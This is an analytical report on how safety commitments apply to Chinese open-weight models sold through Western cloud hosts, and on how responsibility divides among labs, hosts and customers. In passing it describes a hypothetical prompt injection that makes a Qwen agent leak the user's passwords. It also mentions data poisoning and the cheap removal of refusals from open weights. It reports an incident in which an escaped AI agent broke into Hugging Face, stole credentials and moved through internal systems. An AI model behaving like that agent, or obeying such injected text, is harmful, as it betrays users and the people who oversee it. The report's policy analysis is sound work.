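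The Chinese list uses legal names, so DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Moonshot is not on it but may have joined later, since the list covers only the first companies to sign. If it didn't, Moonshot has promised less than the other labs, even though its Kimi K3 licence gives it the most power over its hosts.

The dates in the last column come from two sources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, and gave all three an F for risk assessment. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments it had signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise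 here. Zhipu signed them, and its framework is now almost two years late. Hosting doesn't excuse the delay, because Zhipu can publish a framework no matter who runs its models.

Western companies have a mixed record too. The Future of Life Institute ranked France's Mistral, which also signed at Seoul, below all three Chinese labs, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Nobody enforces the Seoul promises. In July 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was talking to developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

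In 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, published a newer text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. It repeats the December commitments and adds promises to guard against misuse in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally. Elmgren and colleagues report that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commenting on their article calls the new text a work plan that companies hadn't yet signed, and points out that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments. CnAISDA published no list of signatories with the text, so it is safer to hold DeepSeek only to the December version.

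The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has a detailed risk framework, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses to assess the dangers of current models. The framework doesn't bind any of the five companies in the table.

### Is publishing weights "deployment"?

The strictest promise in either document is the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model whose risks are too high. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" but not "deploy". If deploying means running a model for users, Zhipu could upload the weights of a model that exceeded Zhipu's own risk threshold without breaking the promise, and Amazon would be the company deploying it. If deploying means making a model available in any form, the upload itself would break the promise.

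The broader meaning fits the rest of the text better. Signatories promise to protect "unreleased model weights", so the drafters knew that companies release some weights. They also promise to consider foreseeable misuse before deployment. Under the narrower meaning, a lab would have to keep a dangerous model off its own filtered service but could give it to everyone without a filter, which would be perverse. The European Commission takes a similar view of EU law, under which uploading a model to a public repository can place it on the market. But a lab could fairly say that the Seoul wording is ambiguous, and no one has the job of interpreting it.

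Zhipu could also argue that its models aren't covered. The governments at Seoul defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On a strict reading, a model six months behind the best one isn't a frontier model, so Zhipu's pledges don't apply to it. That reading would exempt nearly every Chinese open-weight model and make Zhipu's signature pointless, so it is probably not what the signatories meant.

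The Chinese commitments are clearer on this point. Companies promise to test models "prior to their release or update", which plainly covers publishing weights. They also promise "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese text of the July 2025 version is more exact, specifying corresponding safety measures "when open-sourcing" (开源时). A lab can therefore keep this promise on the day it publishes, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests or releasing a filter alongside it, as Alibaba does with Qwen3Guard, without having to look after the copies later.

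Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul text centres on red lines, while the Chinese one has a line on open source. Neither specifies how dangerous a model must be before a lab should keep its weights private.

Zhipu did treat publishing a model's weights as a separate and riskier step in August 2026. It announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

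### The promises one by one

The table shows who can do what after a lab has published a model. Most rows list promises made in one or both documents. Monitoring use, fixing faults and withdrawing a model are not explicit promises in either, but customers may expect a lab to do them anyway.

| Promise or expectation | The lab | A host | A copy on someone's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can keep it in full | Can repeat the tests on the version it serves | The lab's tests still apply if nobody has changed the copy |
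| Stay below a risk threshold | Only by deciding not to publish | Can refuse to sell a model that is too dangerous | Nobody can keep it |
| Monitor the model in use | Only on its own service | Can do so on its service | Only the owner can |
| Encourage outsiders to report faults | Can keep it, but hears little from hosts' customers | Can collect reports and pass them on | The owner can report to the lab |
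| Fix faults | Can publish a corrected version | Has to install it | The owner has to install it |
| Withdraw the model | Only from its own service and download page | Can stop selling it | Nobody can force this |
| Be open about capabilities and risks | Can keep it in full | Has to add its own filters and settings | The lab's documents still apply to an unchanged copy |
| Protect users' data | Only on its own service | Takes over the job completely | The owner takes over the job |

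Hosting doesn't weaken the developers' promise to test their models, but the Chinese version of that promise is narrower than a Western reader might expect. For large models, companies pledge to give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law. They don't mention weapons or hacking, so DeepSeek could keep the promise by checking whether V4 gives reliable legal advice. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that "safety" in the pledge has the meaning common among Western labs.

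Tests also cover only the model the lab published. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and within two months the model's hacking skill had grown enough that Zhipu delayed the release. Anyone else with the GLM-5.2 weights could in principle have done the same fine-tuning, although few have Zhipu's staff and computing power. A careful lab would therefore have to test what its model could do after more training.

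The Seoul signatories agreed to consider how well their safeguards work when deciding whether a risk is tolerable, so a company that keeps its weights private can count its filters. A lab that publishes its weights can't honestly do so, because the filters don't come with the weights and anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. The same risk threshold therefore ought to be harder for an open-weight model to meet. The December commitments contain no such threshold, only a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which each company sets for itself.

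**Monitoring.** Neither document includes an explicit promise to look for abuse by users. The Seoul companies agreed to monitor how close a model is to a threshold and whether their safeguards are still adequate. The Chinese companies agreed to monitor the software and hardware that run their systems. So a Western host that doesn't look for abuse isn't neglecting something the lab clearly promised to do. But a lab can hardly tell whether its safeguards are adequate if most of the misuse happens on servers it can't monitor.

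The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to encourage third parties to find and report faults. Security researchers can still do this for a hosted model, since they can download the weights and write to the lab, but ordinary users are less likely to. A traveller who gets dangerous advice from Airbnb's assistant will complain to Airbnb. Airbnb may not pass the complaint to its provider, and the provider may not pass it to Alibaba, so the lab can miss the reports most useful for understanding everyday use.

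The promise that comes closest to covering faults is in the December text, where companies agree to detect and promptly deal with data poisoning, the planting of material in training data to make a model misbehave. If a lab discovers poisoning after release, it can clean its data and retrain the model, but the copies already on other servers keep the planted behaviour.

Neither document contains a promise to recall a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights come with "no undo button". That is true of the files, but Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it. If the main hosts dropped Kimi K3, most customers would lose access to it, since hardly anyone can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home. Dropping a small Qwen model that runs on a laptop would do little to limit access.

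A lab can fully keep its openness pledge wherever its model runs, but so far the labs have mostly chosen not to. DeepSeek signed a commitment to inform the public of potential risks through documents such as model cards, but published V4 without any safety results. Hosting makes the omission worse because DeepSeek's other channels, such as its terms of service, don't reach Azure customers.

### A serious flaw in a Qwen model

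Suppose researchers find that one of the Qwen3 models Amazon sells on Bedrock has a weakness that Alibaba's pre-release tests missed. When the model works as an agent and reads a web page containing a certain phrase, it sends the user's passwords to whoever wrote the page.

On its own service, Alibaba can act within hours. It can block the phrase, take the model offline or move customers to an older version, as OpenAI did after a faulty update of GPT-4o. If it keeps records, it can search them for the phrase and warn the customers affected. The Future of Life Institute describes two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one run by the Qwen team on the model and the other by the company's security team. The security team can presumably work faster, but its measures protect only Alibaba's servers. The Qwen team can help everyone by retraining the model, which would probably take weeks. Alibaba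 promised in December 2024 to test updates as well as new models, so it should also test the corrected version before publishing it.

Alibaba can upload new weights, put a warning on the model's page and delete the old files. It can't order anyone to stop using the old weights, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. It also has no list of the companies that have a copy.

AWS could do several things on Bedrock without asking Alibaba:

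1. It could stop selling the model until there was a fix.
2. It could block the phrase for all customers, as it already blocks some requests to Claude Fable 5.
3. It could email every account that uses the model, since it bills them.
4. It could test the corrected weights and install them.

If a flaw in Qwen exposed passwords, AWS might learn of it from a public web page, because it uses Qwen under a public licence and has no known agreement requiring Alibaba to notify it. AWS couldn't easily find out whose passwords were exposed, because by default it keeps no record of requests to Qwen. Only customers that had turned on logging could check. AWS could warn a customer that had imported a modified Qwen model, but it couldn't repair the model.

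Alibaba can reach the unknown owners of copies only by announcing the flaw publicly, but criminals would also learn from the announcement what to put on their web pages. Software companies often deal with this by warning the biggest users privately and publishing the details once those users have installed a fix. Alibaba could do the same with AWS and the other large hosts, which are few enough to contact in an afternoon and probably handle much of the Western traffic. None of the pledges includes this step, although it would take Alibaba very little effort.

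Downloaded copies stay as they are until their owners replace them. Some owners will never hear of the problem. Others will have fine-tuned the model, and the corrected weights won't include their changes, so they will have to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Many would put that off. A company that had built a product on someone else's version of Qwen might not know that the warning applied to it.

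### Amazon's and Microsoft's own frameworks

Amazon and Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments and have published their own safety frameworks. The Seoul text doesn't require them to apply these frameworks to every powerful model on Bedrock and Foundry, since each company's promises cover "their frontier AI models and systems". If the frameworks did cover all of those models, the hosts would supply the safety threshold that the Chinese labs lack.

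Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* similarly requires safeguards when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model has crossed these Critical Capability Thresholds". The thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research. Amazon makes "the development team" responsible for applying the safeguards, and Qwen's development team works at Alibaba. On this wording, the framework doesn't cover Chinese models on Bedrock. It is unclear whether Amazon has revised it in 2026.

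Amazon has tested its own Nova 2.0 Lite for hacking ability under the framework. But the framework doesn't require it to test GLM 5.3, which it sells on the same service, even though Zhipu delayed releasing that model's weights because of its hacking ability. Amazon may still test such models under other internal rules. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS writes that customers want the latest models as soon as possible after release and that Bedrock provides them. That leaves little time for long tests.

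Microsoft's framework is harder to interpret, because it sorts models by how capable they are. The first version, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), was meant to manage risks that could emerge "as AI models increase in capability". A February 2026 revision exempts "less capable models that are governed by Microsoft's broader AI governance program". Neither phrase limits the framework to models that Microsoft trained. Read literally, the framework would cover a DeepSeek model that Microsoft sells as soon as the model became capable enough.

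Microsoft's framework would only partly suit a model like DeepSeek V4. Microsoft could still follow its process of looking for early signs of dangerous abilities, testing more deeply if it finds them, and then deciding whether to deploy the model. But it says the framework rests on "full-stack security" to protect key assets, and security can't protect weights that are already on Hugging Face. The most Microsoft could do about a dangerous Chinese model is refuse to sell it or sell it with tighter controls.

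Microsoft doesn't run the models most likely to be dangerous. Azure customers get Kimi K3 and the GLM models through Fireworks, and Microsoft calls these Non-Microsoft Products. Only a generous reading of the framework would include them. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published an assessment of any Chinese model under it, so there is no precedent to settle the question.

Microsoft's general rules are more promising. In 2026 it reorganised its internal Responsible AI Standard, which now has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, and distinguishes between building a technology and deploying it, according to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026). Such a standard can give duties to a company that sells a model it didn't train. Microsoft says it already uses its internal standards to review the models it sells directly,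 but it doesn't publish the results. Amazon could do something similar by changing "an Amazon frontier model" to "a frontier model on Bedrock", though it would then have to test models from many competitors.

### What survives, and who can check it

The labs can fairly argue that their most important promises don't depend on who runs the model. They choose the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test it before any host receives it. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the models.

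Some safeguards of this kind could last even when people tamper with the weights. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which developers removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learned it. Leaving out whole areas of science, such as the parts of biology that matter for weapons, seems to give lasting protection. In one experiment the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But a version of the method didn't work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and it may not suit hacking, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Still, a lab that promised to filter its data could keep that promise no matter who hosted the model.

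Open release also lets outsiders test a lab's models without its permission. CAISI needed only the published weights to assess GLM-5.2, and CrowdStrike needed only R1's to test it for political bias. Outsiders can test a closed model only through the access its company allows, and the company can change the model at any time. A hosted open model stays the same until the host replaces it, so the lab can't quietly make it worse.

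Chinese institutions test the models too. In July 2025 CAICT, the state think tank that coordinates the Chinese commitments, tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated one model "controllable," three low risk and nine medium risk, and the other two presumably did worse. But most of the published results are anonymous, so a host can't use them to choose between Qwen and GLM.

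Outsiders can test how an open-weight model behaves, which is a good argument for open release. It is a weaker defence of these particular labs, because outsiders can't find out which tests a lab ran or what it decided to ignore. DeepSeek could disclose both for V4 in a few pages. Outside checks also tend to come too late. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been available for three weeks when CAISI published its findings on the model.

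Having outsiders test models before publication would solve much of this problem. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people use a model while they can still change their plans. Zhipu did a brief version of this with GLM-5.3, releasing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is not long to examine a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and neither Zhipu nor its competitors have promised to do the same for future models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

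Beijing could make the delay compulsory. Pledges from the same industry alliance have turned into regulation before. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes partly to recommendations and a joint pledge from 2019 and 2020. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could stop companies from publishing weights, and evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too risky. He thinks it hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. China's current rules on AI services mostly apply only within China, but a rule about publishing weights would take effect before a Western host could download them.

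## Arguments over who should carry the responsibility

Current law requires little of hosts, and the labs' pledges mostly cover the period before release. That leaves open who should prevent misuse of a hosted Chinese model and who should pay for the damage when prevention fails. These could be different companies, just as a fire insurer pays for fires it could not have put out. Some writers on open-weight models would put most of the burden on the developer, others on the host or the customer, and others would divide it.

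### The developer

Only DeepSeek could choose V4's training data and decide to publish the weights, and no host or customer can reverse either choice. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, therefore want labs to publish a powerful model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Putting the work on the developer is also efficient, because a lab only has to remove dangerous material from its training data once for every host to benefit.

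One objection is that a single lab's restraint may achieve very little. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. Likewise, if DeepSeek held back a model, Alibaba or Moonshot might publish a comparable one.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to work out when this objection holds. Withholding a model only delays people who have no other way to get something similar. On simple assumptions, publishing it adds the following to what a group can do after t years:

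q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the yearly rate at which the group would otherwise find a substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal or copy a closed model, and 0.70 for defenders such as independent software maintainers. After one year, publishing the model therefore adds about 39% of its usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For casual criminals, who have almost no other source, it adds nearly 100%.

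The first two figures favour publishing and the third counts against it, so whether to publish depends on how much damage casual criminals would do. Nobody has measured that, and Commey doesn't present the rates as estimates. Commey compares four release policies, the strictest being controlled access and the loosest being weights released with minimal restrictions, and each is best under some assumptions.

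The model gives labs a good reason to train refusals carefully, because refusals may deter casual users even though experts can remove them. Refusals should work better on a hosted service, where customers usually can't change the weights.

Another objection is that making developers liable for downstream harm is especially problematic for open models, a view that Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* attributes to Stanford researchers. A lab that gives its model away earns nothing from most hosts' customers and can't see what they do, so it could face claims over conduct it had no way to stop. A university group would probably stop publishing models in response. Limiting the lab's liability to dangers it knew about, or that reasonable tests would have found, would largely answer this objection.

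A lab can also do a little after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that labs watch for abuse on their own services, since people probably misuse downloaded copies in similar ways, and check modified versions that others publish. DeepSeek could do both and still learn nothing about a particular customer on Bedrock.

### The host

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, suggests that companies providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders" of misuse, meaning those who can prevent it at the lowest cost. In Stout's main example, a competitor copies a lab's model through the lab's interface. The lab can see new accounts, payments, proxy use and request patterns long before a regulator could. A company hosting DeepSeek or Kimi can see the same things about its own customers. It also profits from the traffic, while the developer often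 gets nothing.

The host's position is strongest with a model as large as Kimi K3. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators for its 2.8 trillion parameters, and Semafor puts the cost of the necessary Nvidia chips at several million dollars. The true minimum is evidently lower, since AMD got K3 working on eight of its chips, but that is still far more than most people can afford. Someone who wants K3's help with a cyberattack will therefore usually have to ask a host.

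American restrictions on hosting services and transactions also have a better chance of surviving in court than restrictions on model files. Stout points out that a ban on free model weights under the main emergency powers statute would conflict with the statute's exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provide further evidence of the hosts' importance, although they are writing about competition. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers, so Chinese models used abroad run largely on American chips, often in American-owned data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market. The researchers argue that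 American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread, which undermines Washington's aim of getting the world to use American models.

The same dependence could be useful for safety, because if much of the world gets DeepSeek through American infrastructure, a handful of American companies could greatly improve its safeguards. Washington already treats access to computing as something it can control. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in other countries.

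The main objection is that customers can leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that, in cloud computing generally, a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several others or move to another country. At least sixteen non-Chinese hosts offer DeepSeek's latest model, so moving is easy. A customer can also run a smaller model at home. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no host can see what people do with them.

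Gomes's argument is often good against bans but weaker against safeguards on hosts. Gomes distinguishes restriction that leaves people with no supervised alternative from restriction combined with affordable access to monitored clouds. The second kind would keep more activity where someone can audit it. An ordinary company won't move its customer support to an obscure foreign host because Amazon has added a malware filter. A criminal might, but would then get a less reliable service or a weaker model.

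This advantage probably won't last. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If that continues, a model with K3's current hacking ability will eventually run on a machine that a small criminal group can afford. Hosts can delay misuse by the people who most depend on them, but the length of the delay will vary by model.

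Privacy is the other serious objection. Lennart Heim and others developed the idea of using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries mainly for the training of advanced models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the idea also applies to running them. But checking each request affects users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. A regulator can find a large training run by counting chip-hours, while a request for a password stealer uses no more computing than a request for a recipe, so finding it requires checking its content.

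Hosts could make monitoring less intrusive. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes automatic monitoring that keeps and inspects records only when a very accurate classifier finds signs of particular kinds of misuse. This would suit Bedrock or Together AI, which run the models themselves. It would be much harder to apply to customers who rent machines and run their own copies.

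Hosts could also check who their customers are. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The case shows that a company running a model can withdraw it quickly, but may have to cut off everyone if it knows little about its users.

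### What happened at Hugging Face

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's servers run the agent's code. It then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company afterwards had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse.

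The company's security team first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

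Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the escaped models behind the attack so it could test them. Commey reports that OpenAI's August investigation found that an internal research model was the main cause.

The case shows that a host's safeguards can seriously harm the victim of an attack, because the attacker gains time while the victim's team looks for a model that will read its logs. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight models fill a gap the American labs have left, and that this is a reason not to ban foreign ones. Anthropic and Nvidia also opposed blanket bans on open-weight models that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

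This argument is much weaker against filters on hosted copies of DeepSeek or GLM. A filter on a hosted GLM-5.2 might have blocked the same logs, but Hugging Face could still have downloaded the model and run it without the filter, which it couldn't do with Claude. A host's filter therefore usually hinders customers less when the model is open-weight, at least if they have suitable machines. A small hospital under attack might not have them.

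Hugging Face itself says that the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Commey suggests that hosts could instead approve emergency responders in advance, limit their special access to one particular incident, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and review the work afterwards. This would require hosts to know some of their customers much better than they do now.

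It would also leave out some legitimate users. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. One incident can't show how often safeguards block honest security work. Commey says measuring this would require matched trials.

### The customer

Most hosts, including AWS, Microsoft and Baseten, assign responsibility to the customer in their contracts. Their best argument is that only the customer knows what the model is for. The same answer about drug doses may be useful in a hospital's software but dangerous in a homework app for teenagers, so a host that applied one rule to both would get at least one of them wrong.

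The argument is stronger for AI agents. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that an agent's safety depends largely on its permissions and isolation. If so, much of that safety is up to the company that builds the product, which usually decides both. The firm with the programming assistant chooses whether the assistant can only suggest code or also run it on a user's computer. DeepSeek can't make that choice, and neither can the host if the firm runs the tools itself.

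Some politicians also blame the customer, but for choosing a Chinese model at all. Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chair the two House committees, said in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the companies' "decisions to build their products" on Chinese models threaten critical infrastructure. On that view, Airbnb would be at fault even if it supervised its assistant perfectly. The hosts, by contrast, offer the Chinese models, and their contracts hold customers responsible only for using the models properly.

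Making customers responsible for safety does not work when the customer is a criminal. A contract requiring suitable guardrails will not stop a password thief. The host can close the thief's account afterwards, but only if it finds out about the thefts.

Honest customers may lack the knowledge or money to prevent harm. A firm with five employees can't assess a model whose training data is secret, and it may not know which model a supplier has built into a product. Customers also waste money if each builds the same protection. If 1,000 customers of one host each spend $20,000 on a malware filter, they spend $20 million in total, and the host could almost certainly build one for all of them for much less. By Stout's own test of who can prevent harm most cheaply, the customer should handle the risks specific to its product, and the host should handle those that nearly all customers share.

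### Dividing the work

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, has developed the most detailed plan for dividing the work. The plan draws on a workshop the nonprofit held in April 2024 with GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) sets out the results as fifteen safeguards for preventing, detecting and responding to harm. It assigns each one to the parties best able to carry it out, and often names others who should help.

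| Safeguard | Main responsibility | Should help |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Developer | Companies that adapt the model |
| Test for misuse | Developer | Companies that adapt the model; app builders |
| Add protections for a particular use | Companies that adapt the model; app builders | Nobody named |
| Monitor misuse | Developer; app builders | Companies that adapt the model; hosting services |
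| Act against users who break the rules | Hosting services; app builders | Nobody named |
| Decide when to withdraw a model | Developer; hosting services | Companies that adapt the model |

Developers have a main role in twelve of the fifteen safeguards, app builders in six and hosting services in five. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) called the plan an important step forward.

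The plan oddly gives the developer a main role in monitoring and the hosting service only a supporting one. Yet in the text, Srikumar and colleagues say that services which run models online should monitor their use directly, because these services have more control and a better view of that use. They are surely right about a DeepSeek model on Bedrock, because DeepSeek can't see the requests.

The confusion probably comes from the categories. Srikumar and colleagues' examples of hosting services are GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, all of which mainly distribute files. They list AWS and Azure as suppliers of computing power, a group with no tasks among the fifteen safeguards. They put models that programmers reach through an API under app builders. When Amazon sells access to DeepSeek, it could therefore belong to any of the three groups, and its duties would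 depend on which one it picked. This mattered less in 2024 because few Western companies sold Chinese models. A revised plan should have a separate column for companies that run other developers' models for customers.

Dividing responsibility also makes it easier for each party to assume that another is doing the job, a danger Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge. This danger already affects DeepSeek models on Bedrock, where AWS leaves filters to its customers. A customer who relies on AWS's assurance that the models have built-in safety mechanisms will see no reason to add a filter.

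Gaps in responsibility are a reason to assign tasks more exactly rather than give them all to one party. DeepSeek can't close an account on Azure, for example, and Microsoft can't retrain V4's refusals before DeepSeek publishes the model. A simple rule would help. The host could be responsible for checking requests and looking for abuse unless a customer agrees in writing to take over and shows that it has the means. Customers with good reasons could still turn the filter off, but nobody would end up without one by accident.

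### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the argument depends on facts that hosts and labs could find out or already know.

| Disputed fact | Why it matters | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Do blocked customers move to another host? | If most do, a filter on one host achieves little | Hosts could share figures on accounts they suspend and see whether the same people sign up elsewhere |
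| How soon would attackers get a similar model if a lab held one back? | If it takes weeks, withholding is hardly worth the trouble | Researchers could track how long each group takes to find and use a substitute |
| How often do safeguards block honest security work? | It determines what a stricter filter costs defenders | Response teams could submit logs from past attacks to several hosts |
| How many customers add their own safeguards? | If few do, the usual contracts don't work | Amazon and Microsoft could publish the figures |

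Commey recommends that cloud companies collect evidence on several of these questions, including whether customers switch to substitute services and whether legitimate incident work is refused. The companies have some reason not to publish the results, which might invite regulation.

Better evidence wouldn't settle whether hosts should read customers' requests. Suppose hosts proved that reading 1% of requests would stop half of all serious misuse. A bank, a civil liberties group and the victim of a cyberattack could all accept the figure and still disagree about whether hosts should do it. Srikumar and colleagues' comparison with encrypted messaging narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Studies found that messaging services can often reduce abuse without seeing the messages.

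People also disagree about how much power a few companies should have. Stoica questions whether so few should control the most powerful AI. Making hosts decide which open-weight models are available would give the largest cloud companies similar power. Gomes cites a 2024 finding that only 39 countries had public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips that AI needs, and that the United States and China had almost as many such regions as the rest of the world combined. A strict rule in Virginia may therefore determine which models a clinic in Kenya can use, even though the clinic has no say in the rule.

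The concern in the CSET paper is also partly about values. A perfect filter on every American host would make Chinese models safer and probably more popular, whereas the paper favors less use of them. Someone who cares mainly about preventing cyberattacks would welcome that result, and Stout, who regards cheap open models as ordinary competition, wouldn't object to it.

People differ over what makes a company responsible. Some think a company that profits from a model should pay for the harm the model does, and others would hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm. For most models, both tests put responsibility on the host before the developer. But Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of K3's hosting revenue. If it gets that share, the profit test would make it responsible too, although it still couldn't see what customers were doing.
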